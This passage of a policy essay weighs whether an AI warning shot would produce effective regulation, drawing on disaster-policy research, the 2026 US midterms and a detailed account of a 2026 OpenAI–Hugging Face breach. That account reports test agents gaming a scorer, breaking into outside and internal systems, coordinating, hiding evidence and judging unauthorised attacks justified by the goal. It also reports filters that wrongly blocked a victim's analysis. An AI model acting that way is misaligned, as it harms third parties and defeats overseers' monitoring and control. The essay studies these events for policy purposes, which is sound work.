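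Under a better plan, officials would warn likely targets, such as banks and water utilities, and ask cloud companies to look for signs of the model on their machines. The developer would close the security hole before training anything stronger on the same network. The kind of chip monitoring Barnett and Scher want could help find a thief who needed a large data centre, but it would be much less useful against someone running a single copy on a few machines. Over the following months, regulators could require much better protection for weights, though Barnett and Scher say that how developers could provide it still needs research.

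### Specific plans or general readiness

Responding to theft requires particular steps, which a detailed plan can set out in advance, but it is hard to guess which events to plan for. Suppose a detailed plan gives an 80% chance of a good response to the event it covers and a 10% chance for any other event, while a general plan gives a 50% chance whatever happens. If the detailed plans cover 40% of the warning shots that might occur, the overall chance of a good response is 38%, so the general plan is better. The detailed plans do better only if they cover more than about 57%.

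The break-ins that Anthropic found in 2026 happened during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Few people are likely to predict the next event either, which favours general preparation. This also suits Lifland's idea that advocates could use almost any frightening event.

However, a general proposal can look irrelevant to the emergency at hand. Advocates will have no good answer if a legislator asks how a 60-day wait between models would have prevented a theft of weights. They can partly avoid this problem by adding a specific provision to a general bill. After the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on containing models to FRONTIER (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Proposing an extra provision was much easier than starting a new bill.

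The most useful preparation is probably a general plan with short supplements for particular events. Legal authority, access to companies, emergency contacts and a tested shutdown procedure would help in nearly any emergency. The supplements would list the triggers and first technical steps for events such as a theft, a model that copies itself or an AI-assisted pandemic.

### Is 50% now too low?

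If the second step required only that someone had a serious proposal ready, its probability would now be above 90%. Lifland set a higher standard by requiring a plan for responding well. SAFE AI, the draft international agreement and the work on reporting criteria have brought real progress towards that standard since 2022. The congressional bills count as progress too, because advocates can put forward a plan they didn't write.

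The proposals in Congress still have serious weaknesses. They do not bind foreign developers, their emergency triggers are vague, and they would do little about a copy of a model that has already escaped. Plans can also get worse over time, for example if new training methods make a limit on computation less effective.

A chance of about 70% that a plan roughly as strong as SAFE AI will be ready seems reasonable, so Lifland's 50% seems too low. Using 70% and leaving the other three numbers unchanged would raise the four-step estimate from 0.66% to 0.92%. For a worldwide halt that governments could begin within weeks and enforce, 25% would be more realistic, because the draft agreement exists but most of the means of carrying it out do not. A forecaster who uses 25% should also treat such a halt as less likely than a domestic law to be adopted, but more likely to work.

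## Who could get the plan carried out, and the record after past disasters

A plan has an effect only if a government or company with enough power decides to carry it out. Lifland gave a 35% chance that the alignment community or effective altruists would have the influence to bring that about. In his original post, Soares mainly attacked this step, relying on one recent case, the COVID-19 pandemic.

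### Soares's argument from COVID-19

In early 2021, Soares advised effective altruists to do everything they could to improve government policy on biological risk, as practice for AI. The test case was gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens in ways that may make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. Everyone had now seen what a new virus could do, whether or not such research had started the pandemic. Soares argued that if advocates could not get governments to ban the research after that, they would not get governments to coordinate on AI.

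Soares gave two reasons to expect AI to be harder than risky virus research. First, AI companies stand to make enormous sums by pressing ahead. Governments paid for many of the virus laboratories, and in Soares's view the only people pushing for the work were a handful of researchers who found it interesting and thought it might help. Second, the danger from AI is harder to explain. Officials had just lived through a pandemic, while the case for expecting an AI catastrophe is abstract and disputed.

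When Soares wrote the post in October 2022, there was no worldwide ban. The US government was still funding research that Soares thought made matters worse, and had put little money into measures that might prevent the next pandemic. Soares concluded that advocates had achieved "approximately nothing".

Soares considered two reasons for hope. One was that AI might need only modest help from governments, though Soares could not see why that would be true. The other was that officials listen to senior people, and effective altruists were new to pandemic policy and might have far more influence in 20 years. Soares had some sympathy with this argument, but thought anyone relying on it had to explain why sensible advisers would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

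### What governments have managed before

The simplest reply is that COVID-19 is only one case. Suppose someone in 2019 thought governments were equally likely to be responsive, taking the right precaution after 40% of serious warnings, or unresponsive, taking it after only 5%. One failure should lower their estimate that governments are responsive from 50% to about 39%. The chance that governments take the right precaution after the next warning would then fall from 22.5% to about 18.5%, which is too small a drop to justify giving up.

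One commenter listed cases in which governments had acted sensibly, or at least forcefully:

- After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress took about ten weeks to put the federal government in charge of airport screening.
- Governments and companies spent heavily in the late 1990s to fix the Y2K bug, which threatened to make computers misread the year 2000.
- From 1991, the United States paid to secure and dismantle nuclear weapons in the former Soviet Union, under a programme named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar.
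- NASA set out in 1998 to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide.

In the Y2K and asteroid cases, governments acted before anyone was hurt. The commenter thought the outcome depended on things like whether the danger threatened decision-makers personally, how suddenly the harm arrived, whether it made a good story, and whether influential advisers had a response to offer.

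Daniel Kokotajlo made the point more cautiously, arguing that a government is large and erratic and can handle one problem well while failing at an easier one. A government that failed on pandemics might therefore still behave sensibly about AI, and Kokotajlo tentatively put the chance of that at 10%.

People who had worked on pandemic policy also disagreed about how badly it had gone. A British advocate concluded from the pandemic that influencing policy was easy and worthwhile, and that too few people were trying. In the United States, supporters of pandemic preparedness got $30 billion into President Biden's Build Back Better plan, but Congress dropped the money as the plan shrank. Someone familiar with the episode thought the supporters had enough connections to get the proposal considered but too little power to protect it from competing interests. The same could easily happen to an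 AI bill.

Rob Bensinger accepted that governments sometimes do well, but argued that AI is a harder problem than any they have handled successfully, so Soares's critics need evidence that advocates can get a government to perform better than any government ever has. Bensinger thought COVID-19 was probably the closest test anyone would get before AI itself, and advocates did not even get a response as good as the one to Y2K. Bensinger therefore thought people should rely less on governments, without giving up on improving them.

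The strength of this rejoinder depends on what the response has to achieve. If a national law with inspectors and the power to stop dangerous training would be enough, governments have done comparable things many times. If the world needs to halt AI development for decades, the nearest precedent is the effort to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky found this precedent somewhat encouraging because only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, much as only some countries could mine uranium or build good centrifuges. But AI, unlike a bomb, would make its owner steadily richer until, at some unknown level of power, it destroyed the world. Countries would therefore have much more to lose by giving up AI than they did by giving up bombs.

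### Virus research since 2022

Soares's example now looks less clear. In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and in others with inadequate oversight. The order also paused federal funding for such research in the United States until the White House science office had written a stricter policy. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal research money for up to five years.

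The National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of pathogen studies that summer. But the order had set a 120-day deadline for the new policy, which passed in September 2025 without one.

Advocates of restrictions won something substantial, but it took them until five years after the pandemic began. A similar delay after an AI warning shot could easily be longer than the time left to act. The order is also much weaker than the ban Soares had in mind. It binds only one country, works mainly through federal funding, and could be revoked by the next president.

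It doesn't show that governments eventually learn from disasters, either. The evidence about the virus's origin was still inconclusive in 2025. A major change was the return to office of a president whose supporters widely blamed a laboratory for the pandemic. One political side had taken up the cause after the warning, and it acted when it gained power.

An earlier episode fits Soares's argument even less well. In October 2014, after US government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox, the White House paused funding for certain experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses. No member of the public had fallen ill. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the government replaced it with case-by-case review. Small laboratory accidents had quickly led to the kind of limited response that a pandemic later took years to produce. The size of a disaster is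 evidently not the only factor in whether governments act, and perhaps not the main one.

### Whether worse disasters bring more reform

Political scientists have also studied this question for disasters other than pandemics. Thomas Birkland studies **focusing events**, which are sudden, rare and harmful events that draw attention to a public problem. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. A related article, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), reports that most such events change which issues dominate debate in their field. What happens next varies with the kind of event and with how well the people who work on the problem are organised.

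Getting an issue discussed is much easier than changing a law. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* examines the conditions for changing a law, including media attention, an event that matters to a large part of the public, groups already campaigning on the issue, and existing policy ideas. Only the first two depend mainly on the event.

The broadest statistical test is discouraging. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) found no association between suffering more or worse natural disasters and improving policies for reducing disaster risk. The study covered 85 countries that had reported their progress on 22 activities under a United Nations framework, each on a scale from 1 to 5. It compared the rise in each country's average score between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the country's disasters in 2007–2011, counting events,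 deaths, people affected and economic losses relative to what was normal for that country.

About three-quarters of the countries reported some improvement, but the countries that had suffered most did not improve more. The correlation was very weak and slightly negative, and it stayed that way with different historical baselines and after adjusting for national income, starting scores and type of disaster.

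Individual countries varied widely around these averages, though. Chile and Japan are both rich, and both suffered losses far above their usual level. Chile's score then rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest rise, while Japan's did not change, even though the period included the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear accident.

Japan also shows a weakness in the data. It created a new nuclear regulator in 2012 and kept almost all its reactors shut for years, but its self-reported score for general disaster policy did not reflect this response. Countries can also learn from disasters elsewhere. If Fukushima led Germany to change its policy, a comparison between harder-hit and luckier countries would not count that change as an effect of the disaster.

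A forecaster who knows only how bad a disaster was can therefore predict almost nothing about the reform that follows, though disasters can change policy. Nohrstedt and colleagues suggest looking instead at how polarised the issue is, which groups mobilise, how they explain the event, and whether they can reach the people who decide.

### Mass shootings and the direction of change

US gun laws show how polarisation can affect the response to a disaster. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) covers 20,409 firearm bills and 3,199 enacted laws from all 50 states between 1990 and 2014. It compares changes in states that had just had a mass shooting with changes in states that had not. It counts only shootings in which at least four people died, three or more of them unrelated to the attacker. Such shootings are hard to predict, so a difference that appears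 afterwards is probably their effect.

Sudden, visible harm gets legislators' attention. A mass shooting caused state legislators to introduce 15% more firearm bills the following year, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Each additional death added about 2.3%. Mass shootings accounted for only 0.13% of gun deaths, but by a rough estimate, one death in a mass shooting prompted as many bills as about 125 separate gun murders.

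The laws they passed are a different matter.

| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican-controlled legislature | Democratic-controlled legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Bills introduced | up 48% | up 11%, not statistically significant |
| All gun laws enacted | up 32% | up 7%, not statistically significant |
| Laws loosening gun restrictions | up 115% | no significant change |
| Laws tightening gun restrictions | no significant change | no significant change |

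The only clear change in the law was towards looser gun rules. Each shooting gave supporters of gun control more evidence of the harm guns can do. But supporters of gun rights were better organised, and gun-control groups had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership. Republican legislators also argued that schools needed armed defenders because the danger came from armed attackers. The call for more AI after a cyberattack follows the same reasoning.

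The study could have missed a modest effect on tightening, though, because those estimates are imprecise. Pairs of readers judged from summaries whether each law tightened or loosened gun rules, and they agreed so seldom that the analysis of direction uses only 37% of the laws. After shootings that killed ten or more people, legislatures under both parties did pass significantly more restrictions. This finding rests on only 11 cases (each one state in one year), but it fits what happened in Florida. Within a month of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, in which a gunman killed 17 people, a Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21, but the following year it also allowed teachers to carry guns.

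Public opinion follows a similar pattern. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Attitudes toward Gun Restrictions*, Frey and Kirk found in national surveys from 1987 to 2018 that shootings raised support for stricter gun permits only among Democrats. School shootings were the exception and raised support much more widely. Events that kill children may change opinions across party lines in a way that other events do not.

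For AI, this means the 35% depends on which government responds, as well as on the alignment community. The same incident could lead one government to impose strict rules and another to start a programme to build AI faster.

### Disasters that did change the law

Drug regulation is the standard example of success. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children, most of them in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. Americans learned of their narrow escape from a newspaper story in July 1962. Congress then unanimously passed a much stricter drug law, which President Kennedy signed that October.

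For the United States, thalidomide was close to a pure warning shot, because most of the harm happened elsewhere. But the law Congress passed in response took more than three months to write. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over its prices, and already had a bill. Opponents had weakened it before the thalidomide disaster revived it.

The law's best-known provision required companies to prove that a drug worked. Thalidomide worked as a sedative but was unsafe, and US law had required evidence of safety since 1938. Other provisions were more relevant, such as the one that stopped drugs from going on sale automatically when the regulator failed to object in time. Still, before anyone in Washington had heard of the birth defects, Kefauver had already wanted much of what Congress later passed. This is the best historical support for Lifland's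 view that advocates with a plan can use almost any frightening event.

The 1938 law has a similar history. Reformers had been trying to pass a new drug law since 1933. In 1937, a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans, and Congress passed the law the next year. Congress had also argued for about 15 years over who should pay for oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

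Cases like these can be found by starting from famous laws and working backwards, so they don't show how often disasters lead to laws. Unlike Kefauver, many senators may have had bills that failed without a disaster to help them, or failed even after one. The successes do fit Kingdon's account, in that a bill and a persistent sponsor were already in place when the disaster made opposition embarrassing. The industries could also tolerate the new laws, since drug companies kept selling drugs and oil companies kept shipping oil.

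A law that passes this way may not fit the problem. Birkland (2018) cautions that the appealing idea that disasters speed up policies aimed at the real problem they reveal needs careful examination. According to a brief from the Scholars Strategy Network, official reports written after disasters seldom lead to real learning, because officials produce them quickly, under pressure to do something, and fill them with political rhetoric.

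### Which of these conditions AI meets

| What makes action more likely | AI in the United States, late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Someone has already drafted a proposal | Yes for national rules, barely for a worldwide halt |
| Organised groups support it | Yes, with tens of millions of dollars |
| Opponents are weak, divided or discredited | Partly: companies are rich but no longer united |
| The issue does not divide the parties | Partly: both have critics of AI, but the gap is growing |
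| The harm is sudden, large and easy to picture | Depends on the event |
| One country can solve the problem alone | No, though it could control its own companies |
| The industry can live with the remedy | Yes for testing and inspection, no for a halt |

AI does much better on this list than Soares's argument suggests. Gain-of-function research had weak defenders, but restrictions on it also had few organised supporters outside a small profession, and almost nobody was willing to spend money on an election over the issue. Stricter AI rules have powerful supporters and opponents, and some of the supporters' money comes from an AI company.

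AI policy is also young. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes what the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call a **policy monopoly**, in which a settled group controls both how people define an issue and who takes part in decisions about it. Policy can then stay the same for decades, until the monopoly breaks down. The United States has no long-established AI regulator that companies could have captured, and companies, campaigners and both parties still disagree about what the problem is. This makes sudden policy change easier, in either direction.

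The last two rows matter most for a halt. Tighter drug laws made a country's drugs safer whatever its neighbours did, but a country that stopped training advanced AI would still be exposed to systems built elsewhere. Its AI companies would also lose their main business. None of the successful cases had to overcome both obstacles.

### What the November 2026 elections showed

The midterm elections were the first in which campaign groups on both sides of the AI debate spent heavily. The main industry network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state rules. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants binding safety rules, and its nonprofit arm received $40 million from Anthropic. Both work through super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections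 as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Hashim (2026) argued in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that this made strong AI legislation much more likely, partly because industry groups had done badly and safety groups well, so members of Congress would have less reason to fear the industry's money. Hashim expected a law with tough safety standards and mandatory testing to pass in the first few months of 2027.

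The industry has lost some of the elections it spent money on. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the state's Republican Senate candidate, who lost after her opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts three competitive general election races that the network entered, and it lost all three.

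Total win rates are weak evidence of influence, because groups can raise them by giving to candidates who are certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, which advertised a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates had won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

The safety groups' victories deserve the same suspicion. Of the nine candidates Gage names as backed by the Public First network in the general election, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. The network had the same cause and donors in every race, so the difference in results has much more to do with party than with AI. In Florida's 25th district, the industry's network backed the Democrat against Public First's candidate, and the Democrat won. Two other groups attack politicians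 they see as too close to the AI industry. All 11 of their targets lost, but most were Republicans in a year when more than 40 House seats changed hands. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the Democratic wave.

A primary is a cleaner test because both candidates belong to the same party. In June, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had helped write New York's AI safety law and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost despite the greater spending on his side. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the safety groups would have had an ally in Congress either way.

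By Gage's count, groups favouring stricter rules outspent the industry's groups in the election cycle by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, which few people would have predicted in 2022.

What voters wanted is less clear. They sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim agrees that the subject has become politically important but thinks AI decided few votes outside local contests. Opposition to a data centre is often about electricity bills, noise or land, but it could still slow AI down, even if no one in Congress accepts an argument about misaligned AI. Hashim cites a warning from the bank Goldman Sachs that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data-centre capacity.

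The alignment community has more allies than it had in 2022, but they want different things. Anthropic's money supports testing and inspection, not a halt. The groups that attacked candidates with industry ties care most about who controls AI. A coalition like this could get a law such as SAFE AI passed after a warning shot, but it would probably split over anything more drastic.

### The president's signature

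Donald Trump remains president until January 2029, and a bill needs either his signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

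Hashim gives several reasons why Trump might sign. The president hates losing and may replace the advisers who led the party to defeat. AI companies have begun to soften their opposition because the next president could be a Democrat. Some Republicans want to claim the issue for their party. Sean Spicer, Trump's first press secretary, argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* that the party should write Trump's AI accord into law and win the argument by 2028. But a president who has lost Congress may prefer to fight Congress, and a law written by his own party would probably be milder than SAFE AI.

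The opportunity to pass AI legislation may be brief. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht advised people who want such legislation to prepare for the period just after the midterms and get something passed before the primaries end the opportunity again. A warning shot in the spring of 2027 would come when a new Congress had bills ready, whereas one in the summer of 2028 would come during a presidential campaign, when each party might prefer to blame the other.

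### Is 35% about right?

Based on the statistical record alone, the number would be lower. But the averages for natural disasters and mass shootings include many cases where no good proposal was ready or opponents of reform held power afterwards. Lifland's third step assumes that a good plan exists, and it now applies to a country whose incoming legislature favours regulation. The drug and oil laws passed in similar circumstances.

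If a revealing warning shot happened in the next two years, such as a developer catching a capable model working against it, there might be a 65% chance that Congress would pass a law about as strong as SAFE AI. If Congress passed it, there might be a 60% chance that Trump would sign it or Congress would override his veto. Together, these give a 39% chance that the law would be enacted, slightly above Lifland's guess. Both estimates are judgements, and the second could change quickly if the president took a firm position.

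After a more ambiguous event, such as a cyberattack that people blame on a foreign state, an estimate of 20% would be more reasonable, because officials could easily respond by buying more AI for defence. Even after a revealing event, there is perhaps a 5% chance that governments would agree on a worldwide halt and begin it within months. No past disaster has led the world to give up something so profitable, and the United States and China would both have to agree.

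Multiplying the 70% chance that a plan as strong as SAFE AI is ready by the 39% chance that it is adopted gives about a 27% chance that a revealing warning shot would lead to such a law. Lifland's numbers for the same two steps give 17.5%. For a worldwide halt, a 25% chance that a plan is ready and a 5% chance that it is adopted give only about 1%.

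## The OpenAI–Hugging Face breach followed through the four steps

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The breach offers a check on the estimates above because it provides evidence about the first three of Lifland's four steps. Nobody can yet judge the fourth, which is whether the response will change the long-term outcome.

### What the agents did

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents try to break into a piece of software and bring back hidden data as proof. The company had left off some of the safeguards used in its public products to measure the models' full ability. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). *Brief independent investigation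 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a higher figure, "tens of thousands". The three investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. They sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files.

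The breach seems to have started with impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that before the breach, the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. OpenAI at first said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The attack did not raise their scores. Most of the agents had already cheated to get an answer the scorer would have accepted, but they wrongly believed it would also check how they got it.

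Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and downloaded four of the company's private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. Over the following week, agents attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster.

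Some agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but that the goal still called for it. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Many also looked for ways to alter or delete the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found disguised commands in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale.

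This is closer to a revealing event than the attack AISI reported that month, because these agents tried to deceive their developer and attacked its computers. But they were still trying to pass a test OpenAI had set them, and there is no sign that they had any aim that would have lasted beyond the test.

### Five days without a culprit

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that AI agents had carried it out but not whose they were. It assumed that an attacker had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used a model without safeguards. On that assumption, the event was human misuse and the lesson was to improve defences. Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can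 download, and advised other companies to keep a capable AI model ready on their own machines.

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". The damage hadn't changed, but people now knew that nobody had ordered the attack, so what had been a warning about criminals became a warning about developers losing control of their own systems.

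That change depended on OpenAI making the connection and admitting it. The company had already missed several signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. According to OpenAI's full technical report, a security alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were misusing the network, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI had tools that read its models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not using them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these tools would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

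As Platformer pointed out, OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the policy research group IAPS, warned that what the public and policymakers learned would depend on voluntary disclosure. Even the outside investigation did not cover how OpenAI had handled the incident, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators stated that they had noted any removals that were important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their wording.

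Lifland's 75% for occurrence therefore assumes, without stating it, that someone who knows what happened will say so. Hugging Face detected this intrusion itself, which would have made silence risky for OpenAI. OpenAI would have been under much less pressure to disclose a breach that stayed inside its own network.

### Warning, testing error or publicity

Few people with influence dismissed the breach. OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot" in August, and so did Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, told senators, "These are our warning shots."

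The main argument for treating the breach as a testing error is that OpenAI had turned safeguards off. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) notes that some observers raised this point about both OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents. OpenAI's findings partly support the argument. When the company repeated the test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

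That is reassuring for OpenAI's customers but less so for everyone else, because developers have to test each new model's full abilities somehow. In the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*, Deirdre Mulligan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, asked how risky such tests are if developers have no other way to set them up. OpenAI also traced part of the problem to training, so a better-designed test would not have fixed that part. Complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents both became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and training rewarded some of the cheating.

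Publicity is a weaker explanation. An AI company can gain when people believe its models are frighteningly capable. But Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone linked it to OpenAI, and OpenAI's admission led to a Senate investigation of the company and a lawsuit against it.

More commonly, people accepted that the breach mattered and took it as support for a position they already held. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, took it as proof that AI safety needs openness and "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Others were alarmed that Hugging Face had resorted to a Chinese model because of American safety filters. Ogles and Ramirez (2026), the chairman and senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, wanted to understand the limitations of those filters and how to make testing more secure. According to a Senate Commerce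 Committee release, Senator Maria Cantwell cited the breach as a reason for federal testing of advanced models.

These reactions fit Elmore's argument that people understand an event through ideas they already hold. People cited the same incident as evidence for looser filters, open models, better cyber defence and stricter government testing. Some of these would reduce the danger from misaligned AI, but wider access to powerful models might increase it.

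People seem to have taken the breach more seriously as details emerged. In July, according to Fortune (2026), AI executives pressed OpenAI for more information, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions. The reports of 26 August, which described hundreds of agents organising an attack and trying to hide the evidence, caused a second round of alarm. Two weeks later, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in response to OpenAI's findings. A group of agents giving one another orders is harder to describe as a technical fault than a model escaping from a test.

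### Which plans were ready

FRONTIER, which includes security audits, and the House shutdown bill both appeared two days after OpenAI's admission. Reuters reported, in an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office, that the White House was monitoring the incident.

Neither bill could have helped with this breach, even if it had already been law. The attack on Hugging Face was over before the government or the public knew OpenAI's models were responsible, and officials can't make use of an order to shut down a model unless they know something is wrong. The people who could have stopped it were OpenAI's on-call staff in June and early July.

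OpenAI has since written a rule that they should pause the activity when they receive one of the most severe alerts about a model's behaviour, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A short, specific plan of this sort would have been most useful in June. It might have stopped the run and needed no legislation, but the company did not have one ready.

Other proposals followed over the summer. METR wanted companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers had acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause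 advanced development until a federal regulator set safety rules. At the hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm suggested strict liability, which would make companies pay when their agents injured people or damaged critical infrastructure, even if no one had been careless.

Lifland's second step therefore went about as well as the 70% estimate suggests. Legislators had drafts they could introduce or amend immediately, but these were about preventing or handling the next incident.

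### Who acted

OpenAI acted first and did the most. It took the internal model out of use, restricted internet access for risky work and required monitoring of models' reasoning during tests and training that involved its more capable models and tools. It also paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August. The company moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and said the delays to its research were significant.

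This was a move in the direction Larsen had predicted in 2022, but OpenAI has not published figures that would show whether it shifted most of its resources to alignment. By late August, some of the paused work was resuming. The change also did not quickly fix the problem. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach, though Astra usually recognised that the results were not real.

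On 28 July, more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter came out a week after OpenAI's admission, so the breach may have led some people to sign, but a letter with that many signatories could easily have been in preparation already.

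Their employers followed in September. Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, warning that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. *AI leaders beg*, an Axios article from December, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. It also reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's more detailed November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

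In Congress, the most persistent response came from Hawley, a Republican. In a letter to Altman, he called OpenAI's failure to take more drastic action "reckless", complained that the company had removed important details from its report, and asked 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The day Hawley sent the letter, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the access needed to assess its models.

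Altman declined to appear at Hawley's hearing on 30 September. Painter testified that the agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating, and that the attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious project. Daniel Kokotajlo, now head of the AI Futures Project, warned that companies might soon leave it to AI systems to build their own successors. But the senators spent part of the hearing on China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, argued, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," and Gary Peters, a Democrat, shared her concern. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China, which controls its internet so tightly, would let rogue agents loose in its economy.

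A witness from the security company Dragos described an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, that failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. This was useful advice for cyber defence, but it would have done little about agents that a developer could not control.

The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious. In November, nonprofits including Public Citizen brought a much broader case against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, *Claims Journal* reported. The nonprofits want to stop further development of the most advanced models, and they cite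 company leaders' warnings about the danger.

President Trump refused to slow AI development, but his government did talk to China. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, an Axios article from September, reports that the US announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents after a summit that month. When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). An incident channel could help if agents from one country attacked systems in the other, but it does not limit what either country builds.

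| Date in 2026 | Response | Power to make companies change |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | House bills on shutdowns and security audits | Only if enacted |
| 28 July | *Pacing the Frontier* letter | None |
| By 26 August | OpenAI's training pause and monitoring rules | Within OpenAI, which can change them |
| 10 September | Hawley's investigation | Pressure to give information |
| September | Company leaders' calls for a slower pace | None |
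| September and November | US–China talks | No limits on development |
| 29 September | Lawsuit over the breach | Only if the court grants an order |

By 4 December, more than four months after OpenAI's admission, Congress had not enacted any of the three main federal bills on advanced AI. The reporting laws that bound companies, in California and the European Union, predated the breach. The most important restrictions the breach had prompted were ones OpenAI had placed on itself.

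### Whether public opinion moved

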